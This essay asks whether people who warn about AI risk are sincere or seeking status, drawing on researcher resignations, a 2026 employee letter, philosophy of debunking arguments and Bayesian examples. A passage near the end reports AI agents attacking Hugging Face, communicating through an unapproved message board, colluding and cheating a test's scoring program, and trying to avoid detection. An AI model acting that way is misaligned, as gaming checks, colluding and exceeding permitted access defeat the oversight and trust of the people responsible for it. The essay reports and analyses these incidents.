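Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by a user called simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85 per cent of everything his family owned. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with at most about $350,000:

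$2 million × 15 ÷ 85 ≈ $350,000.

After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity. Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his, according to the encyclopaedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. His refusal is still informative because he thought he was giving up the money at the time.

He doesn't seem to have been looking for fame. In the discussion he said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". But people in AI safety admired his decision as soon as they heard of it. simeon_c suggested that funders give him money or "social reward". Another reader argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety. By that standard, refusing kept such positions open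 to him, and he now leads the AI Futures Project. Someone who wanted only that community's respect might conceivably have refused too, but only if he valued it more than most of his family's wealth.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity before any of it vested. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months, and that employees' stock starts vesting after six. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a critic who thinks talk of doom raises share prices could say he profits from it. But he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would presumably make his shares worth less.

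Someone who wanted only admiration could have waited two months, collected the stock and then resigned. But leaving early made a better story. Mills notes that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested, and her headline was about the equity Coxon gave up. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether. If he does, he gives up the easiest way to recover the money, which would be to join another AI company.

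His fame makes the case harder to judge, because even an insincere researcher might have given up his stock to reach more than 100 million people. But he could hardly have expected that large an audience. Six weeks earlier he had signed an open letter along with more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies, and that didn't make him famous. He probably expected much less attention than he got, and only the attention he expected bears on his motive. Now that people know such a resignation can bring fame, the next one will be weaker evidence of sincerity than his was.

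### Those who stayed and those who left quietly

Hubinger backed Coxon the next day and kept his own job. Amodei gives similar warnings, so Hubinger probably took little risk by agreeing with them in public. The content of his statement is better evidence of his motives than his willingness to make it. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to solve it. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, so he was reporting on his own work. Someone who wanted to be seen as saving humanity would more likely have said that the work was going well. But candour can also win respect, especially from colleagues who already know how the work is going, so his admission is only moderate evidence against vanity.

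A wish for public attention can't explain why people leave without giving a reason. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months in 2024. Some may have been frightened, and others may have had better offers. At least three of the eight people Goldman named, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, were working for other AI companies in July 2026, so leaving one AI company evidently doesn't require giving up the industry or its pay.

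Their silence is also hard to interpret. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after the agreements became public, OpenAI had barred hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it or mentioning the ban. An outsider could not have told whether someone who said nothing had left out of fear or boredom. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI's long-term safety team in February 2024 and at first declined to say why. That June, he and Kokotajlo were among the current and former AI company employees who published a letter about what they called "serious risks". They also asked for protection from retaliation, as described in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

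Former employees who kept quiet to protect their shares chose money over any admiration they could have won by speaking. This is some evidence that they cared less about admiration than critics might expect, but it doesn't show whether they thought AI was dangerous.

### The employees' letter

The letter that Coxon signed, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all employees of companies building advanced AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want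 a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Most of the people who signed the 2026 letter probably gave up very little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, Amodei signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her boss, whereas the people who signed the 2024 letter had worried about retaliation. Someone who wanted only admiration could easily have signed in 2026, so a named signature is very weak evidence of sincerity.

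The anonymous signatures are better evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, includes 267 of them, nearly a quarter of the total. These people got no public credit, so a desire for it can't explain why they signed, though some may have told their friends. Their choice to stay anonymous also suggests they saw some disadvantage in using their names, even with two of the largest companies supporting the letter.

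Most employees didn't sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count that uses LinkedIn staff numbers. By that evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. If signing was a good way to impress people at Anthropic, or if everyone there felt obliged to follow Amodei, it is surprising that nine in ten hadn't signed. However, many may not have heard about the letter on its first day.

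The letter warns that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but it doesn't mention extinction. Soares welcomed that warning but complained that other phrases, such as "address emerging risks", played down the danger. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks more people were able to sign because it doesn't spell out the existential risks. If he is right, mentioning extinction would have put off some AI company employees. We would expect the opposite if talk of extinction reliably raised people's standing among their colleagues. The omission also means that a signature doesn't prove the signer fears extinction.

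Signatories could add a public comment, which would have been an easy way to show off, but only 70 did so on the first day. Leo Gao of OpenAI warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps getting better at creating better AI, and compared it to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely, which was riskier to write under his own name. Other comments were much less alarming. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred planning it to improvising in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted this disagreement. If people were competing to sound the most worried, we would expect fewer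 of these milder comments.

Schulman said he signed in public because he thought the letter would help create "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate, a reason unrelated to admiration. A company is more likely to agree to slow down if it knows that people at rival companies want the same, which it can't learn from a secret list. The organisers did think about prestige, though. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name, but that the organisers decided it was "cooler" to list him by his pseudonym.

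### What the companies gave up

Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A pause gives an AI company's rivals time to gain on it, so it is more than talk. But any company whose software had broken into another business would have good reason to stop and find the fault, even if its executives saw no risk of extinction. OpenAI had also promised to pause development if a system reached the highest risk level in its safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought this might have happened, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. The pause might therefore have come from fear of extinction, fear of lawsuits or a wish to look responsible.

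Anthropic's warnings may have hurt the company more clearly. In April 2026 it disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic later had to suspend two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. If the April warning helped bring about those controls, it harmed Anthropic's business as well as publicizing its models. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of a model when officials found that it had similar capabilities.

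The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The refusal hurt Anthropic, but it wasn't about extinction, so it is little help in judging whether Amodei believes his warnings. It does make a desire for the approval of people in power less plausible as his main motive. He could still want AI researchers to admire him, and nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to resist the same pressure.

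### Building what one fears

The critics' strongest point is that many people who warn about AI keep building it. Everyone on the July list worked for a company developing advanced AI, and some worked on pretraining, the large first stage of training that gives a model most of its general ability. Someone who wanted only admiration might choose to both build AI and warn about it, because this offers the pay and prestige of a leading AI company as well as respect for worrying about the consequences.

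The builders reply that if they stopped, others would do the same work with less care. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer that both slow down, but if one slows down alone, its rival takes the lead and the danger remains. If the rival slows down, the first company can take the lead by continuing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Investors add to the pressure, since about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A company's failure to stop on its own is therefore weak evidence that its leaders aren't afraid.

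Coxon's account of his colleagues' reasoning was less flattering. In posts translated into Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but he thought they were making an arrogant gamble in believing that they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

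The belief he describes is very close to the heroic-role version of the status explanation. So the defense of the builders against a charge of insincerity depends on a belief that makes them look unusually responsible. The belief may still be true, but Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

The builders' reply also works better for some jobs than others. If a safety researcher quits, her company may replace her with someone less careful, or with nobody. If a pretraining researcher quits, his company may get a little slower, which he ought to welcome if he thinks everyone is going too fast. He can answer that someone equally skilled would replace him within a month. If so, he does little harm by staying, but he can't claim to be protecting anyone unless he uses his position to make the company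 more careful.

We can partly test whether builders mean what they say. Someone who continues only because his rivals won't stop should welcome a rule that stops everyone, and he should be able to say what would make him quit. The July letter goes only a little way towards this, because it asks for the means to slow down but leaves open whether anyone should use them. The legislation Amodei later proposed would go further. A harder test would be a binding limit that left his company permanently behind a competitor. His support for it would be strong evidence that he cared more about the danger than about being the one to deal with it, but we would learn little from his opposition, since he might sincerely believe that the more careful company should lead.

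## What a warner's motive says about the danger

Even if critics are right that people warn about AI mostly to look important, that doesn't make AI any safer. Whether a future machine could escape human control depends on how people build it and what it can do, not on why people warn about it.

### Judging a claim by its origin

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study indicates she can't win without it. Her motive is poor, but her position may still be right. If the position had instead cost her campaign money, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make her correct. Similarly, Coxon's decision to give up his equity is evidence that he means what he says, but little evidence that AI will kill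 anyone.

A similar mistake is to reject advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a neighbour who recommends regular exercise but takes none. Likewise, if people who warn about AI keep building it, that may be a reason to doubt their sincerity, but not to think AI is safe.

The origin of a belief matters when it shows how reliable the belief is. Klement imagines someone who gets his opinions from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Once we learn this, we lose our reason to trust him, but we can't conclude that he is wrong, since the toy is right about half the time. To conclude that he is probably wrong, we would need his source to be wrong more often than right. Klement thinks such sources are rare, though he mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their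 parents believe.

How much a speaker's motive matters also depends on whether they are offering testimony or an argument. According to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, facts about a person can affect how much weight we give their testimony, but not whether their argument is sound. If an AI researcher says she has watched a model do something alarming, we are relying on her word, so her motives matter. But we can examine Bostrom's argument that a machine would have reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever he hoped to gain by publishing it.

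Few of us can check every step of such an argument, so we trust the speaker on the steps we can't. Cegłowski addressed his outside argument to people in this position. Being wary of a clever stranger whose reasoning you can't fault is sensible, but it can only return you to what you believed before you met him.

### Explaining a belief away

Philosophers have studied a more careful version of the critics' reasoning, called a debunking argument. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. The reader should stop believing the book, although the events might, by coincidence, have happened.

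A debunking argument has two premises, that the facts don't explain why people hold a belief and that a belief with no such connection to the facts is unjustified. Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that people use such arguments about both values and ordinary facts.

To debunk concern about AI, a critic would have to show that people worry because worrying wins respect, and not at all because of what AI can do. This is much harder than showing that worrying wins respect. A student might take up the subject to impress her friends but later study the evidence carefully, and her belief would then rest on the evidence.

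The danger and the respect could also have a common cause. Korman describes replies of this kind, in which a third factor explains both the belief and the fact that makes it true. For example, rapid progress in AI could make the machines more dangerous and make people who warned about them early look wise. Respect for those people would then rise with the danger, and a newcomer who copied them for their prestige would be right, though partly by luck.

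Debunking is more useful against the argument that so many experts are worried about AI that there must be something to worry about. Klement notes that this kind of argument works only if the best explanation for people holding a belief is that it is true. A critic can fairly answer it by offering a better explanation, such as conformity or a wish for admiration. If the critic succeeds, the experts' worry stops being evidence of danger, and we have to look for other evidence. Most AI researchers' worry is unlikely to come from a wish for public admiration, since they report it in anonymous surveys, but it could still come from conformity.

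### How much a motive weakens a warning

We can use invented numbers to see how much a motive weakens testimony. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger from AI is grave. An expert would warn you with probability 0.6 if it is grave and 0.1 if it isn't. If she warns you, the chance that the danger is grave becomes

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24, or 24 per cent.

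Now suppose that people admire experts who warn about AI, and that she likes to be admired. She would warn you with probability 0.9 if the danger is grave and 0.75 if it isn't. Her warning now raises the chance only to

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.75) ≈ 0.06, or about 6 per cent.

The likelihood ratio has fallen from 6 to 1.2. If she would give the warning whatever the facts were, the ratio would be 1 and your estimate should stay at 5 per cent. Her wish for admiration can make the warning useless as evidence, but it is no reason to go below 5 per cent.

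You usually won't know her motive. If you think she is equally likely to be either kind of expert, her warning raises the chance to about 8.5 per cent, which is much closer to 6 than to 24. A sincere expert therefore loses most of her influence even if her listeners are only half convinced that she is vain. This gives anyone who wants to ignore her a reason to encourage that suspicion.

A warning should make you less worried only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger isn't grave. A company might behave like this if it advertised imaginary dangers and hid real ones. If it warned with probability 0.2 when the danger was grave and 0.4 when it wasn't, its warning would lower the chance of grave danger from 5 to about 2.6 per cent. A critic who treats the warnings as evidence that AI is safe has to show that companies are behaving in something like this way. Coxon's account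 of executives who are more frightened in private than in public suggests the opposite.

How much a second expert's agreement adds depends on whether she is copying the first. On the same numbers, two impartial experts who reached their views separately would raise the chance from 5 to about 65 per cent. If the second would repeat whatever the first said, true or false, her agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 24 per cent. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that a follower's agreement is not always worthless. She may have chosen carefully whom to follow, for example, and her choice is then some evidence that the expert is good.

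### What the sceptics have at stake

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) notes that Nvidia sells more chips if AI develops at full speed. Protecting against rogue AI agents also requires chips, and in September 2026 Nvidia released a system for controlling agents that it said could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The company therefore benefits most if its customers are worried enough to buy protection but governments aren't worried enough to slow AI down. Huang's public position, that safety is "paramount" but talk of human extinction is nonsense, suits that interest well, though he may believe it and may be right.

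People's statements are stronger evidence when they go against their own interests. Suppose a chip executive, who has an interest in dismissing the danger, would do so with probability 0.98 if it isn't grave and 0.8 if it is. If you start with a 5 per cent chance that the danger is grave, his dismissal lowers it only to about 4 per cent. A warning from him would raise it to about 34 per cent, because he would rarely give one if the danger weren't grave.

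Investors in AI companies have much the same interest as Nvidia. So do some accelerationists, who think excessive regulation is a greater threat than AI itself. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, names Marc Andreessen and LeCun as accelerationists. Andreessen invests in technology companies and LeCun runs one, and both may also gain respect from investors and founders who look down on doomers.

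Academic critics usually have less money at stake, but they compete with AI safety researchers for attention and funding. A professor who has spent ten years studying biased algorithms may resent it when reporters ask her only about extinction. Her standing, like a safety researcher's, depends partly on persuading people that her subject is more urgent.

Häggström, who mostly sympathises with AI safety, suggests psychological reasons why such critics dismiss extinction. Some may have joked about science fiction so often that they came to believe AI safety was silly. Others may see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, which makes it hard to think about a disaster that kills everyone. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and turns to psychology only after arguing that the critics' reasons are weak. That is the right order, but anyone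 who finds those reasons stronger than he does doesn't need his explanation. Likewise, anyone who finds the arguments for AI risk stronger than the critics do doesn't need vanity to explain why people fear AI.

In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what we should do when all the experts may be biased. The Parliament of Australia's guide *Expertise and public policy* suggests several questions for policy makers who can't judge technical claims themselves, including how many experts agree, what interests they have and how good their track records are. These questions help only a little in judging the risk of human extinction, because both sides have interests and nobody has a track record of predicting it. But the guide also tells policy makers to ask whether they can make sense of the arguments, and they can make some progress on that without trusting anyone's character.

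### Evidence that doesn't rest on a warner's word

The best evidence of this kind comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unapproved message board. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then cooperated for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

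METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of them and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

The investigators were not completely independent. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote, according to beSpacific's copy of the report (2026). They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong version found the terms far too restrictive and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access they get after a plane crash. METR and Redwood also study AI risk for a living, so alarming findings make their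 work seem more important.

We still have to trust the investigators to some extent, but they described events that left records, so another team with access to those records could prove them wrong. Nobody can similarly disprove a researcher's statement that the chance of extinction feels like 10 per cent.

The incidents support the early steps of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They show that agents can pursue an aim their makers didn't intend, work together and try to avoid detection. But these agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and OpenAI stopped them. The incidents don't show that an AI would want to get rid of people, or that it could.

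We should also expect such incidents if extinction is not a serious risk, because software often does things its makers didn't intend. If the incidents had a probability of 0.9 when the danger is grave and 0.5 when it isn't, they would raise the estimated chance of grave danger from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Someone who thinks they would be very surprising in a safe world should use a number lower than 0.5, which would raise the estimate further.

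We need further arguments to conclude from these incidents that AI could cause human extinction, and we can judge those arguments without knowing why anyone makes them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* tries to judge Yudkowsky and Soares's book this way. The reviewer has argued with Yudkowsky for years, but she sets aside what she could say about him and asks only whether the book is right. She agrees that a superintelligent machine with long-term goals and no concern for people could destroy humanity. But she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend two assumptions they need: that nobody could soon build a superintelligence without such goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

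The sceptics' arguments should also be judged separately from their motives. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. To survive without us, it would need automated mines, power plants, factories and shipping, and people could intervene at each stage of building them. One of the four writers is a vice-president at Google, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but we don't need to trust Google to know that today's chip factories need human workers.

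We can also see the argument's weakness without considering motives. A machine that needs people has a reason to keep some of them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Häggström points out that an AI without robots could get things done by deceiving and manipulating people. Richards and colleagues propose countering manipulation by teaching people about AI and developing better defences, as companies do with phishing emails. That may work against today's systems, but it is less reassuring against a machine much cleverer than the people it is trying to fool.

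### Who gets a hearing

Motives matter more when governments choose whom to listen to. Officials can't consult everyone and are likely to invite people who are already famous. If dramatic warnings bring fame, officials will hear too much from the people who give them, even if all of those people are sincere.

An adviser can also be right about the danger and still recommend a remedy that suits him. A chief executive who wants to be humanity's protector may prefer rules that let careful companies keep building AI, because a complete ban would leave him without that role. Officials therefore need to examine his remedy separately, even after accepting his warning. They can ask him to declare his shares, but they can't learn from a disclosure form how much he enjoys being important. They would learn more by also questioning someone who would lose out under the remedy.

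Sceptics have influence too. Hong reports that Trump phoned Huang during a presentation and dismissed AI doomerism. If officials discount Amodei's advice because he might want glory or profit, they should discount Huang's for the same reasons.

The other worry is that famous people's fears crowd out everyone else's, as in the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Richards and colleagues support this complaint, arguing that governments pass only so many laws and people can pay attention to only so much. Häggström cites two early studies as evidence against it. Grunewald found that AI ethics, the field that studies present harms, gained attention and resources in 2023 after the open letters about extinction. That study can't show that the letters caused the increase, because many other things changed that year, including the release of better chatbots. In an experiment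 by Friedrich, people became more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics after learning about AI safety concerns.

Both studies are about interest in subjects, not about whether the people affected have access to officials. Public concern about biased software could grow while officials still hear about it mainly from Altman and Amodei, and seldom from people who lost jobs because of it.
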